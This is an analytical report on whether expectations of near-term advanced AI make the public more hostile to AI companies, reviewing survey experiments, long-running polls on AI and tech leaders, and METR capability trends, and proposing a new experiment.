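American respondents expected AGI three years before human-level AI, although many specialists use the terms almost interchangeably. They may have thought "general" described the chatbots they already knew. The median estimate for sentient AI was also five years in 2023, according to *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*. People who give the same number for human-level, superintelligent and sentient AI may just mean "fairly soon".

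Whether the public's timelines are longer or shorter than the experts' depends on the milestone and how it is defined. In the 2026 panel, experts put the eight-hour software milestone seven years earlier than the public did. But their median date for AGI was 2050, assuming it arrived before 2100, which they thought 80 percent likely. Superforecasters' median was 2047. Under the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, AGI had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks, and cost no more than five times as much as human labor. The Americans who said in 2023 that AGI was two years away almost certainly had a less capable system in mind.

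### What changes people's minds

Personal use of AI can make progress obvious or hide it. Someone who tried ChatGPT in late 2022 had probably never had a real conversation with a machine. Later models improved a great deal at mathematics, science and programming, but a person who uses a chatbot to write emails would hardly notice, because the old version wrote good emails too. To see the improvement, she would need a problem that the old version couldn't solve.

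News coverage can tell people about progress they can't see for themselves. In February 2026, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* presented METR's chart to general readers and reported that the latest results had turned the dial "from feverish to panicked". But readers may not have understood what the chart measured. People often misinterpret it, according to *MIT Technology Review*, as cited by Newsroom America. For example, they could easily mistake a 12-hour horizon for an AI working alone for 12 hours.

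It isn't clear that such stories have changed many minds. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where credit cards are a 7 and electricity is an 8. The public's average rose from 7.18 to 7.25. The superforecasters' average rose more than five times as much, from 7.50 to 7.89, so they seem to have reacted more strongly to the year's progress. The question was about impact, though, so the answers might not reflect a change in when people expect advanced AI.

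Fors Connolly and colleagues found in their survey that 83 percent of Swedes expected AI to bring major medical breakthroughs. They say the news may also have influenced this result, because the fieldwork overlapped with the Nobel Prize for the researchers behind AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the structure of proteins. But the survey ran from June to October 21, and the prize came in October, so the prize can't explain much of that 83 percent.

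More knowledge of AI doesn't always go with shorter timelines. Among Swedes who expected uncontrollable superintelligence, those who said they knew more about AI gave slightly later dates. Education was not significantly related to any of the dates.

AI companies' forecasts have been more reliable than many people assume. Todd found that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and that what they said would happen in six months usually took six to 18. People who tripled the predicted times would have had fairly accurate expectations, more so than people who dismissed the forecasts as sales talk. That suspicion was still reasonable, because the companies profit when investors believe that advanced AI is near.

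### The disappointment of GPT-5

A weak product launch can make people think AI progress has stalled. Expectations were high when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and many users were underwhelmed. People who worry about AI risk argued at the time that the public and officials would take one disappointing product as proof that talk of advanced AI was hype, and that this would give them a false sense of security.

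METR's measurements support the part of this argument about progress. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, which beat the previous record of 1 hour 50 minutes and was about 49 percent longer than that of o3, an OpenAI model that METR had added to its chart less than four months earlier. The older trend, which *METR Time Horizons* gives as a doubling every seven months, implied an increase of about 44 percent over that period. GPT-5 was therefore almost exactly on trend, and people were disappointed because of what they expected from a model with that name.

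Some of the disappointment was reasonable. A commenter on tdo's post thought GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes was strong evidence against *AI 2027*, which projected 4 hours by the end of 2025. The commenter didn't expect any model to reach eight times GPT-5's horizon that year, and was right, since the record was still only 1.5 hours the following April. But anyone who concluded that progress had stopped was soon proved wrong. Before the end of 2025, METR reported a 50% horizon of about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, more than twice GPT-5's.

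The evidence that the launch changed public belief is weaker. Many people who complained about GPT-5 follow AI closely enough to have had expectations of it. The public's answers to the impact question changed little over a period that included the launch. Most people may never have noticed it, or GPT-5 may have lowered their expectations and later models raised them again. To find out, researchers would have needed to ask the same people for their timelines in July and September 2025.

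The argument does identify a problem for the nearness hypothesis. If people judge AI by its most famous products, then *a*, the effect of an event on perceived nearness, can be negative even when the event is an advance. For example, a developer could release the world's most capable model and leave the public thinking advanced AI is further away than they had thought before.

### Fast, close and bad

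People can believe that AI is moving fast without believing that it is close to any particular threshold, or that crossing the threshold would be bad. Many more Swedes expected medical breakthroughs from AI than expected it to do every job, which suggests that many of them expect great things from AI without expecting it to match people.

Survey questions about AI progress often combine more than one belief. In the 2023 AIMS survey, 49 percent of Americans said AI development was too fast, an answer that combines a belief about its speed with disapproval of that speed. A person might also give that answer because legislation is slow. The Swedish question about superintelligence beyond human control combines a level of capability with a bad outcome.

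The belief that AI is moving fast looks fairly secure, but only in the sense that few people hold the opposite view. Only 2.5 percent of the AIMS respondents thought AI was developing too slowly. But people who hold this belief don't have a specific rate of progress in mind. If they did, the public would hardly expect AI to take ten years to go from 3-hour tasks to 8-hour ones.

People's beliefs about thresholds are much less firm. The answer went from "in five years" to "never" when both the wording of the question and the country changed. Fors Connolly and colleagues say it is unclear how informed the guesses in their survey were.

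The public's unease about AI doesn't seem to depend on AI reaching any threshold. In the 2026 panel, 42 percent of the public predicted that AI's overall impact on the United States over the next 20 years would be positive, compared with 57.5 percent of experts and 69.8 percent of superforecasters. Two thirds of the public expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, which today's chatbots could do without getting any smarter. Superforecasters gave the earliest date for the eight-hour milestone and were the most optimistic about AI's effects, while the public gave the latest date and was the least optimistic. This is the reverse of what one would expect if pessimism came mainly from thinking advanced AI is near, but it is only weak evidence because the groups differ in so many other ways.

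Loosely held timelines also make the hypothesis harder to test. If only 40 percent of the variation in people's stated dates reflects lasting differences in belief, and the rest is guesswork that would change if they were asked again a week later, then the slope of hostility against stated dates will be only 40 percent as steep as the real relationship. A survey could find that people who expect advanced AI soon are barely more hostile than anyone else, even if hostility depends strongly on perceived nearness among the few who have a settled view.

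## Experiments that tell people advanced AI is near or far

If people hold their AI timelines this loosely, those timelines should be easy to change. In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tried to change them in a survey experiment with 2,440 American adults. Three groups each read that experts expected "transformative AI" to arrive in a different year (2026, 2030 or 2060), and a control group got no date. They defined transformative AI by its ability to replace workers in a wide range of professions rather than by its general intellectual ability.

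This experiment is probably the most direct test so far of the nearness hypothesis, and the date given in the texts made very little difference. But the texts barely shifted people's estimates of when AI would take jobs, so the experiment provides little evidence about how they would react if they came to believe AI was close.

### Why a nearer date should worry people more

Menon and Zhang drew on *construal level theory*, which holds that people picture distant events abstractly and near ones concretely. Someone who hears that AI will replace workers in 2060 might think vaguely about the future of the economy, while someone who hears 2026 might think about her own job and mortgage.

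If concrete threats frighten people more, the 2026 group should have been the most worried about jobs and the most supportive of government help, and the 2060 group the least.

In the theory, an event can also feel distant because it will happen far away, or to strangers, or because it seems unlikely. This makes the prediction less clear, because an early date brings the event closer in time but can also make it seem less likely, and these two effects could cancel out. In March 2024, for example, many people may have found it absurd that AI would replace teachers and nurses by 2026.

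### What Menon and Zhang found

In each text, experts predicted that machine learning and robotics could replace people in jobs ranging from software engineering and legal work to teaching and nursing. Participants then estimated when AI would automate their own job and other people's jobs, and rated their confidence in those estimates. They also rated how much they worried about job loss and how much they supported policies including a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone), job retraining, limits on automation and more funding for AI research.

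According to the study's abstract in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), shorter timelines generally did not make people more concerned about job loss or more supportive of a basic income, retraining or limits on automation. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups that had read a text, those people were more concerned about unemployment caused by technology than the control group, but their policy preferences were no different.

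*People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), UC Merced's news story about the study, gives two incompatible accounts of who became more worried. The first is that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs. The second, later in the story, is that only the 2060 group was significantly more worried than the control group. The second is more likely to be right, because the study's abstract is consistent with it and contradicts the first. It is the opposite of what construal level theory predicts. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found 2060 more credible than an imminent date.

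That explanation is plausible, but the two texts may have had the same effect. Even then, one group could by chance differ significantly from the control group while the other didn't. How likely this is depends on how small an effect the experiment could detect.

### How small an effect the experiment could detect

Assume that the four groups were equal, with 610 people in each. The smallest difference between two groups that an experiment can reliably detect, in standard deviations, is

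2.8 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in the two groups. (The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, the usual threshold for statistical significance, and 0.84, which gives an 80 percent chance of crossing that threshold.) With 610 people in each group, this comes to about 0.16 standard deviations. An effect of that size would move an average person from the 50th percentile of worry to about the 56th. So the experiment would probably have caught a moderate effect of the date, but could easily have missed a small one.

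Combining the three groups that read a text allows a comparison of 1,830 people with the 610 in the control group, which lowers the smallest difference the study could detect to 0.13. This helps explain why the combined groups showed an effect on worry when the groups with shorter timelines did not.

If all three texts increased worry by 0.1 standard deviations, whatever the date, each group would have about a 40 percent chance of differing significantly from the control group, so we'd expect one or two of the three to do so. The combined comparison would reach significance slightly more than half the time. Menon and Zhang's results look a lot like this. The simplest reading is that people worry slightly more when they read that AI will take jobs, and that the year in the text makes little difference. To show that 2060 was more worrying than 2026, Menon and Zhang would have needed a significant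 difference between those two groups.

### A date that people didn't believe

The first section's formula applies to worry as well as hostility. According to UC Merced, the texts did not meaningfully change people's estimates of when job losses would occur, although readers predicted automation somewhat sooner. The change in perceived nearness, *a*, was therefore close to zero, so a × b would have been small for almost any value of *b*, the effect of each year nearer.

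Suppose, with invented numbers, that a text made people expect automation half a year sooner on average, and that each year nearer raises worry by 0.2 standard deviations. The text would then raise worry by 0.1 standard deviations, which would probably be too small for the experiment to detect. But if a famous AI result later convinced the same people that automation was five years nearer, their worry would rise by one standard deviation, a very large change in public opinion. Menon and Zhang's results are compatible with this, and also with expected timing having no effect on worry (*b* = 0).

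The small average change could also hide larger individual changes. Someone who expected AI to take her job in 2028 might have relaxed a little after reading 2030, while someone who expected 2050 might have moved her estimate earlier.

The study does provide evidence about *a*, suggesting that a short text reporting an expert forecast isn't enough to make people expect AI much sooner. Menon and Zhang called Americans' beliefs about automation "stubborn". That stubbornness was justified for the 2026 date, since AI has not replaced workers across most professions. People might also react differently now. More Americans are negative than positive about AI in every survey compiled in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026), and today's AI might make an early date easier to believe than it was in March 2024.

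Another experiment found that timing did matter. In *Temporal Framing in Balanced News Coverage of Artificial Intelligence and Public Attitudes*, Choi presented AI's effects as coming in either the near or the more distant future. The near-future version made people see more risk in AI but not more benefit. Construal level theory can explain this too, if people focus on the advantages of distant things and the problems of close ones.

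Choi's result is a reason not to treat Menon and Zhang's as conclusive. The two experiments measured different things, and a person can see more risk in AI generally without worrying more about her job. She can also see more risk without blaming anyone for it.

### Changing what people fear

Experiments that describe what AI might do have changed opinion more than those that describe when it will arrive. In the largest study of the first kind, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi ran three experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT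 rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the quality of writing would be the same across groups.

The headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. On a five-point scale, the increase was 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the increase was 0.31 points, but that result was no longer significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses.

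Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to know whether talk of extinction distracts people from harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses, and found no consistent sign that it does. People thought AI was more likely to cause these harms than a catastrophe even after reading the alarming headlines. This matters for the nearness hypothesis because someone who has just become more afraid of extinction still has her older complaints about AI, and could turn against developers for either reason.

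The headlines also changed how dangerous people thought AI was, which is different from how near they thought it was. A person can come to think that AI could kill everyone without thinking that it will happen any sooner. Hoes and Gilardi asked how likely various outcomes were "within the next ten years", which is partly a question about timing. But someone could give a higher number because she thinks powerful AI will come sooner or that it will be more dangerous when it comes.

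The 19 outcomes included feelings toward AI and signing a petition for responsible AI development, but none were about the companies. The petition comes closest to measuring action, though people could sign it without feeling any ill will.

In another experiment, from May 2024, Americans read a mock news article of about 400 words on either AI's benefits or its risks, while a control group read only a definition of AI. The article on risks covered errors in health care, surveillance and students who no longer learn to write. It lowered support for developing AI by 0.67 points on a seven-point scale, while the article on benefits raised it by 0.24. The published text gives the same two numbers for a different question, whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks, so one pair may be a copying error. The article on risks also lowered people's expectations of AI's effects on jobs, health care, safety,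 education and quality of life by 0.80 points, and increased support for federal regulation by 0.21.

These effects are large for a survey experiment, but the comparison with the control group isn't entirely fair. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, and the control group had no article to read. That left 1,330 people in the control group but only 829 and 877 in the two article groups. If impatient people have different views about AI, some of the difference from the control group comes from removing them. The comparison between the two articles is safer because the same rule applied to both.

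Length and detail probably matter too. In an earlier experiment by Bingaman and colleagues, people read one sentence for or against AI, along with an image. The negative sentence included the possibility that AI "could spell the end of humanity". Support for developing AI was 55 percent among people who read it, 58 percent among those who saw no message and 59 percent among those who read the positive sentence. If a sentence about the end of humanity lowers support by three points, the effect of a sentence with a date in it might be too small for a survey of ordinary size to detect.

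The article on risks could make people dislike AI without making it seem closer. A realistic news story about advanced AI arriving soon would usually also describe its effects on people, and that description alone could make readers hostile.

### Fear of automation and demands on government

In three earlier experiments by Zhang, raising awareness of automation did not increase support for policies that would prepare workers for it, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *No Rage Against Machines* (2019). *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reports that the information did change what people believed about the risks of automation, unlike in Zhang's experiment with Menon. The earlier experiments are therefore better evidence that people's beliefs about automation can change without changing their politics, at least on that kind of policy.

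The effect may depend on which policy people are asked about, though. Haslberger and colleagues also describe an experiment in Spain by Gallego and others, where reading about the risks of technological change made people more supportive of slowing the change down but not of compensating workers. Support for slowing the change is closer to hostility toward developers than support for compensation is.

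### Letting people use AI

People who see what AI can do may react differently from people who read a warning about it. In July 2023, Haslberger and colleagues recruited 1,041 working-age adults in the UK who had ChatGPT accounts and asked them to improve an email about a workplace dispute, judge how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answer questions about a complicated passage. The researchers encouraged a random 504 of them to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to. They paid a bonus to the top tenth of each group to make people try harder.

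Using ChatGPT made people view AI more favorably. Those in the ChatGPT group were 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to call AI a serious threat to humanity or to want government limits on it. They were also 5 to 8 points more likely to expect AI to benefit people like themselves and to say that products using AI had more benefits than drawbacks. They were no more afraid of losing their jobs, even after seeing ChatGPT do office work.

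This is some evidence for the objection that people will come to like AI because it is useful. If using ChatGPT made anyone think advanced AI was closer, the experience seems to have outweighed any alarm this caused. But Haslberger and colleagues didn't ask about timelines, so *a* may have been zero again, meaning that nobody's timeline changed.

ChatGPT had no average effect on fears about jobs, but the results differed between men and women. Without ChatGPT, 13 percent of women and 8 percent of men thought they were likely to lose their job to someone better with technology. With it, 7 percent of women and 10 percent of men thought so.

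People in the ChatGPT group also placed themselves further to the left and supported government retraining programs more strongly. Haslberger and colleagues think these participants expected to benefit from AI themselves but worried about other workers. If so, they saw that AI could hurt others and looked to the government for help without turning against the technology.

The participants already had ChatGPT accounts, although 23 percent said they never used them, and people who refuse to open an account might be harder to win over. The tasks also took less than half an hour, which is too little time for participants' employers to notice that ChatGPT could do them.

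### The missing question about developers

These experiments measured people's views on jobs, policies and AI itself. None measured anger at AI companies, blame of them or trust in them, and there seems to be no published experiment that changes people's timelines and then measures any of these. Menon and Zhang's study, for example, could not have shown whether people held OpenAI responsible, even if its texts had convinced everyone that AI would take their jobs within two years.

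A newer trial, *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* (Bottan and Preuss, 2026), won't fill this gap. It was registered in June with a planned 1,500 participants. Some watch a video explaining how technology can replace workers, others watch one on how it can make workers more productive, and a control group learns about unrelated economic theory. Near the end, a random half of all participants also read that AI may increase the returns to owning businesses, software and data centers, and that wealthier households own most of these assets. The registry lists no results yet.

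The second part of that trial might make people resent whoever is getting rich from AI. But Bottan and Preuss plan to measure views about inequality, taxes and regulation, and their list of outcomes doesn't include opinions of AI companies. They also don't vary what participants are told about when advanced AI will arrive.

Other surveys have already asked suitable questions about AI companies. In the Sentience Institute's *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, 23 percent of American adults trusted AI companies to put safety over profits, and 27 percent trusted the creators of an AI to keep control of it. The same 2023 survey asked when people expected advanced AI, so researchers could use its data to check whether those who expected it soon trusted the companies less, though not whether one caused the other. YouGov has asked people whether they like AI companies as well as whether they trust them.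 *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reports that about three in five Britons said they weren't fans. A few questions like these would have added about a minute to Menon and Zhang's survey.

### An experiment that would test the hypothesis

To test directly whether beliefs about AI progress shape hostility toward AI developers, researchers would need to change when people expect advanced AI, change as little else as possible, and then ask them about the people building it.

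Researchers would first survey a large group of people before giving them any information. They would define advanced AI in plain words and ask how likely it is to exist in 5, 10 and 30 years, a question that people who think it will never exist can also answer. They would also ask whether its arrival would be good or bad, and what people think of AI companies. A few weeks later, a random half would read that advanced AI is probably a few years away, and the other half would read that it is probably decades away.

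The researchers would not need to deceive anyone, because serious forecasters disagree by decades. Each group could read real forecasts, along with the forecasters' reasons and track records. Knowing that other experts disagree would weaken the effect on participants, but it would also make the texts more believable than a bare claim that AI will replace nurses in two years. The researchers should first test the texts on a small sample and rewrite them until they change people's answers about timing. Otherwise, they risk repeating Menon and Zhang's experiment at greater expense.

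Both texts should describe the same AI system, with the same benefits and effects on jobs, and leave out how AI companies behave. This won't prevent every unwanted inference. People who read that advanced AI is a few years away may still conclude that AI companies are reckless, because there is so little time to make it safe. That inference arguably belongs in *b*, since it follows from AI being near. Asking whether data centers have already raised local electricity bills, as in the first section, would help to catch inferences that don't follow from AI being near.

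The survey should then ask separate questions about trust, anger, blame and support for regulation. For blame, people could divide 100 points among AI companies, the government, the businesses that replace workers with AI, and anyone else they hold responsible. This would show whether people who feel threatened blame developers or someone else.

The researchers could also give each participant a few dollars to keep or donate to a group that campaigns against AI companies. Unlike stating an opinion, donating would cost participants money, though it wouldn't show who would join a protest, let alone attack anyone. The researchers should also ask whether participants think anything can stop advanced AI. If people told that advanced AI is near are angrier but donate less, resignation might be the reason.

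The experiment would need many more people than Menon and Zhang had. Suppose the texts make the two groups' beliefs about timing differ by 0.3 standard deviations, and believing that advanced AI is one standard deviation nearer raises hostility by 0.2 standard deviations. The groups would then differ in hostility by only 0.06 standard deviations, and detecting that reliably would take about 4,400 people in each group. If hostility in the first survey correlates at 0.7 with hostility in the second, adjusting for people's earlier answers cuts this to about 2,200 per group. Recruiting that many people is feasible, since Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) recruited 11,418 in the United States, Germany and Italy for a survey experiment on why AI hasn't become a strongly polarizing political issue.

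The researchers should also plan in advance to analyze people who expect advanced AI to be good separately from people who expect it to be bad. Someone who thinks AI will cure her illness might like developers more after reading that it is three years away, while someone like Mara, who thinks they are gambling with her life, would like them less. The average effect could then be zero even though nearness strongly affected both of them. If only people who expect harm became more hostile, the hypothesis would be true of them, and public hostility would depend on how many of them there are.

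If participants' beliefs about timing changed but their hostility didn't, even among those who expect harm, that would be strong evidence against the nearness hypothesis for mild hostility. It wouldn't be conclusive, because reading a forecast is not much like watching a machine do your job. A longer version could randomly assign participants to receive regular news about either AI progress or unrelated science for six months. The AI news would probably change timelines more than a single text. But it would also cover layoffs, lawsuits and the private lives of chief executives, so it would be harder to show that people were angry because they thought advanced AI was near.

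## What polls show about AI and its developers as the technology advanced

Polls can't isolate a cause as experiments can, but they can track opinion over years, not just after participants read a text. Some have asked Americans the same questions since before ChatGPT, and they show that opinion soured as AI improved, though not steadily. In the longest series, nearly all of the increase in concern came between December 2022 and August 2023, and concern barely rose over the next three years of rapid progress.

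### Five years of the same questions

Pew Research Center asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. Gallup asks whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of each. Most of the results below come from Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) and Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). The 2024 result comes from Gallup (2024).

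| Year | Pew: more concerned than excited | Gallup: AI does more harm than good |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% (November) | Not asked |
| 2022 | 38% (December) | Not asked |
| 2023 | 52% (July–August) | 40% (May) |
| 2024 | 51% (August) | 31% (April–May) |
| 2025 | 50% (June) | 31% (May) |
| 2026 | 52% (June) | 39% (May) |

Pew's 14-point jump came in less than eight months. ChatGPT had been out for about two weeks at the time of the December 2022 survey. By the next survey, OpenAI had released a much stronger model, GPT-4, and hundreds of AI researchers and executives had publicly warned that AI poses a risk of extinction. The jump is the best evidence for the nearness hypothesis in any of these polls, because a machine that can suddenly hold a conversation might make people think advanced AI is close.

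But only 18 percent of adults had ever used ChatGPT by July 2023, according to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026). Everyone else knew it secondhand, and the news covered cheating students and threatened jobs as well as what ChatGPT could do. Pew's question doesn't mention timing, so the answers can't separate these causes.

From then until June 2026, the figure stayed between 50 and 52 percent. In the final year alone, the tasks that AI could complete on METR's benchmark became several times longer. The flat polling figure doesn't refute the hypothesis, since people's sense of how near advanced AI is may have changed as little as their concern did. Pew's question also doesn't measure how strongly people feel, so someone who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and terrified in 2026 would have given the same answer both times.

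Average concern stayed flat as AI advanced, but it rose in some groups and fell in others. Among adults under 30, concern rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 55 percent in 2026, while among those aged 50 to 64 it fell from 59 to 47 percent. Between 2023 and 2025, concern rose from 46 to 51 percent among Democrats and fell by 9 points among Republicans, according to Pew Research Center (2025). Roser reports that by June 2026 it was 56 percent among Democrats and 49 percent among Republicans.

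Gallup's polls fit a simple link between progress and hostility even less well. AI improved every year from 2023 to 2026, but the share of people who saw more harm than good in AI fell by 9 points in the year after May 2023, mostly because people over 30 became less negative, and rose by 8 points in the year to May 2026. Gallup surveyed more than 3,000 people each time, so chance can't explain swings that large.

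In 2023 and 2026 Gallup also asked how AI compares with people at particular tasks, which is close to asking how near AI is to human ability. The share who thought AI was worse than people fell by 7 points for driving, 6 for financial advice and 5 for medical advice, but on every task more people still rated it worse than better. So Americans came to see AI as slightly closer to human level, and they were about as likely to call it harmful in 2026 as in 2023.

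### A slide and a partial recovery

More frequent surveys make it easier to connect a change in opinion with an event. In surveys by Navigator Research, a polling project that also publishes political messaging advice, AI's net rating (favorable minus unfavorable) fell from +8 in December 2025 to −9 in September 2026 (Boudreau, 2026, *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical*).

Two other pollsters found no such slide during 2026. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released at the end of September, 53 percent said AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, compared with 55 percent in March. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed about 1,300 people in each of two waves, most of whom took part in both. The share who expected AI's impact on the country to be negative was 42 percent in February and March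 and 39 percent in June and July, a difference that could be due to chance.

All three could be right if opinion worsened mostly between autumn 2025 and March 2026. Gallup's increase, between May 2025 and May 2026, fits that timing. So does the finding in *AI Trust Report 2026* (Laughlin, 2026) that trust in the AI industry peaked in October 2025 in surveys by the polling company Morning Consult, even though people kept using AI more.

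AI capabilities grew quickly that winter, which is consistent with the nearness hypothesis, but people were also turning against data centers. In Navigator's polling, opposition to building one locally rose from 32 percent in December to 58 percent in September, and the most common worries were higher utility costs (44 percent) and scarce water (38 percent). This opposition can grow even when people's view of AI's impact does not get worse, as happened between the two waves of Annenberg's panel, when opposition to local data centers rose from 49 to 61 percent.

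Some of the decline in AI's net rating reversed within weeks. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) reports a net rating of +1 for October 1–5. In September, the leaders of several AI companies had called for a slowdown and warned of AI's dangers. At the end of that month, President Trump met technology executives at the White House and argued that the companies should regulate themselves. Between the two surveys, AI's net rating rose 16 points among Republicans and 22 points among men aged 55 and over.

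Results from groups this small are noisy, and Navigator doesn't claim that the meeting caused the change. Republicans may have taken a cue from the president, or warnings from the industry may have briefly frightened people and then faded from the news. Both explanations seem more likely than Republicans in particular deciding in those few weeks that advanced AI was further off.

### What wording changes

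By autumn 2026 several pollsters had asked whether AI was good or bad, and their results look very different. Roser compared five surveys with random samples and found that the results depend a lot on whether the question offers a middle answer. The table gives the latest figures from the same five organizations.

| Survey | Question | Negative | Middle | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June | More concerned or more excited | 52% | 37% | 9% |
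| Gallup, May | More harm or more good | 39% | 52% | 9% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | Impact on the US over ten years | 39% | 35% | 18% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | More harm or more good in daily life | 53% | Not offered | 34% |
| ABC News, October | Good or bad for society | 57% | Not offered | 42% |

The negative share is 52 percent in Pew's survey and 57 percent in the ABC poll, but the positive share is only 9 percent in Pew's, compared with 42 percent in ABC's. Pew offered a middle answer and ABC did not. The questions differ in other ways too, but many people who choose the middle answer seem to lean toward AI when they have to pick a side. Few Americans are enthusiastic about AI, though many are mildly in favor of it. Only 2 percent told ABC that AI was extremely good for society, while 17 percent said it was extremely bad.

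Wording can even reverse the order of the age groups. In Pew's survey, people aged 65 and over are the most likely to be more concerned than excited (59 percent). In Annenberg's, they are the least likely to expect a negative impact (30 percent, compared with 47 percent of those under 30). Perhaps older people worry about AI but expect the country to cope. Either the old or the young could appear more hostile to AI, depending on the poll.

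Opinions of AI's speed are more consistent. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organization, in which 64 percent of respondents said AI was developing too fast, 27 percent said the pace was about right and 8 percent said it was too slow. In February, Pew found that 63 percent thought AI was developing too quickly. This suggests no increase over a busy eight months, although Pew also let people say they weren't sure, and 16 percent did.

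Polls differ most on extinction. Quinnipiac found in September that 73 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. A few weeks later, 33 percent told ABC there was a high risk of human extinction from AI. These answers are compatible because people can be concerned about something they consider unlikely.

The fear is not new. In August 2023, 75 percent of Democrats and 78 percent of Republicans told YouGov that AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race, according to WIOD's *Poll* (2023). The belief was therefore common before the progress AI has made since then. Because the wording was "someday," people who agreed may not have expected the threat to arrive in their lifetimes.

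Not all of these fears are about developers, either. Asked to choose, 52 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent worried more about AI agents acting on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Among Quinnipiac's respondents, 47 percent chose slowing down, while 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety. These fears and preferences amount to hostility only if they come with ill will.

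When Pew asked people in February what type of AI first came to mind, 29 percent named chatbots, 8 percent named robots or something from science fiction, and less than 0.5 percent mentioned AI agents. This supports Herd's argument that polls mostly measure attitudes toward the systems people already know.

### AI companies and their leaders

Americans seem to like AI companies less than they like AI. Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) reports that 23 percent of people in battleground congressional districts viewed AI companies favorably in July and 65 percent unfavorably. In the national survey that September, 42 percent viewed AI itself favorably and 51 percent unfavorably. The populations differ, so the gap is approximate. In Quinnipiac's national poll, 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 45 percent had none.

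The reasons people give for their hostility toward AI developers have little to do with when advanced AI might arrive. In the same battleground survey, 65 percent agreed that AI chief executives belong to "a corrupt elite" who profit from harmful, addictive products and use the money to manipulate politics. *Big Tech is a Big No in the Battleground* (Boudreau, 2026) also reports that the messages about technology companies that concerned people most were about harm to children and products that cost people money.

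But Navigator chose those statements, and the one about a corrupt elite is loaded enough that many people would agree with it about almost any industry. The survey also didn't offer "they are building something that could replace us" as a complaint, so we can't tell from it how many people would have picked that.

The most striking result for individual leaders is how few people know them. The first two columns of this table come from Navigator's October survey, and the last is calculated from them.

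| Leader | Favorable | Unfavorable | Unfavorable, among people with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk (X) | 36% | 56% | 61% |
| Mark Zuckerberg (Meta) | 27% | 53% | 66% |
| Sam Altman (OpenAI) | 13% | 22% | 63% |
| Dario Amodei (Anthropic) | 6% | 12% | 67% |

All four are about equally unpopular among people who have an opinion of them. Altman and Amodei have better net ratings than the other two only because 65 percent of Americans don't know Altman and 83 percent don't know Amodei. Verasight's *Many Americans don't know who Sam Altman is* (2026) reports that only 31 percent were unfamiliar with Altman in April, but Verasight also let people answer that they were neither favorable nor unfavorable, and another 24 percent did. Of those with an opinion, 61 percent were unfavorable, close to Navigator's figure.

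These unfavorable ratings can rise simply because a person becomes better known, which can mislead anyone who uses them to test the nearness hypothesis. If Altman became as well known as Zuckerberg, and the people who had just learned about him split the same way as those who already knew him, his unfavorable rating would rise from 22 percent to about 50. That would look like a surge of hostility during rapid AI progress, even though nobody who already knew him had changed their mind.

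Unfamiliarity probably also inflates some reports of distrust. Wilkins (2026), in *Young People Hate AI CEOs*, describes an August survey by CNBC and Generation Lab of more than 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34. When asked whom they trusted to act responsibly on AI, 69 percent said they didn't trust Altman. The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026) reports that more than three in four said the same of Amodei. Many of them had probably never heard of him, and people can distrust a stranger without hating him.

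Amodei's company polls much better than he does. In May, Axios (2026) and the Harris Poll published a reputation ranking of the 100 most visible companies in America, in which Anthropic came 15th and OpenAI 68th. Respondents rated only companies they were at least somewhat familiar with (The Harris Poll, 2026). In Caltech's sample of registered voters, 74 percent had heard of OpenAI and 47 percent had heard of Anthropic, so the group that rated Anthropic was smaller and probably more interested in AI.

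That may account for some of the difference in rank, but conduct probably matters too. Both companies build some of the most capable AI systems, so a belief that advanced AI is near should count against them about equally. Earlier in 2026, though, Anthropic refused to let the military use its technology for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) found that people in both parties praised the refusal. (The question described it in terms that made it sound admirable, and someone who heard only the government's side might have answered differently.)

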